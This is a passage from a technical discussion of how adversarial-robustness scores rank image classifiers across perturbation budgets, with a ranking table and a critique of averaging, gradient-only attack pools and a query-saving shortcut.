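| Budget type in training | Place under ℓ0 | Place under ℓ1 | Place under ℓ2 | Place under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |

Each of the four winners had been trained against the type of budget on which it won. A ranking under ℓ∞ alone would have put three of them in the bottom half.

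Users of the score still have to decide which budgets matter. Every classifier's area is divided by the same number, so the score ranks classifiers by average perturbation size, counting images that a classifier mislabels from the start as 0. A classifier that withstands almost 4 steps on every image ranks below one that withstands almost 1 step on half of them and almost 9 on the rest, although the first is far more robust at 2 or 3 steps. The top-ranked classifier under ℓ∞ had a robust accuracy of 66.7% at 8/255, slightly below the 67.9% and 67.8% of the next two. Scionis and colleagues themselves advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their purpose.

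The attack frontier is also only as good as its pool. All seven attacks rely on gradients, so a classifier that masks its gradients could rank too high. Adding a black-box attack to the pool would help, but it could change the order, because the new attack may find smaller perturbations for some classifiers and not for others. (Adding another classifier changes the scores but not the order of the existing ones.)

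The ordering problem also affects a shortcut that Scionis and colleagues suggest for testing a new defense. The tester attacks the new defense with only 4,000 queries per image and rejects it if its curve is already below that of an established defense attacked with 12,000. More queries can only lower the new defense's curve, so it would stay below. But the established defense's curve is also an upper bound, and an attack from outside the pool might lower it more than it lowers the new defense's curve. The shortcut saves computation when ranking defenses by the attacks in the pool, but proving that the established defense is more robust would require a certificate.
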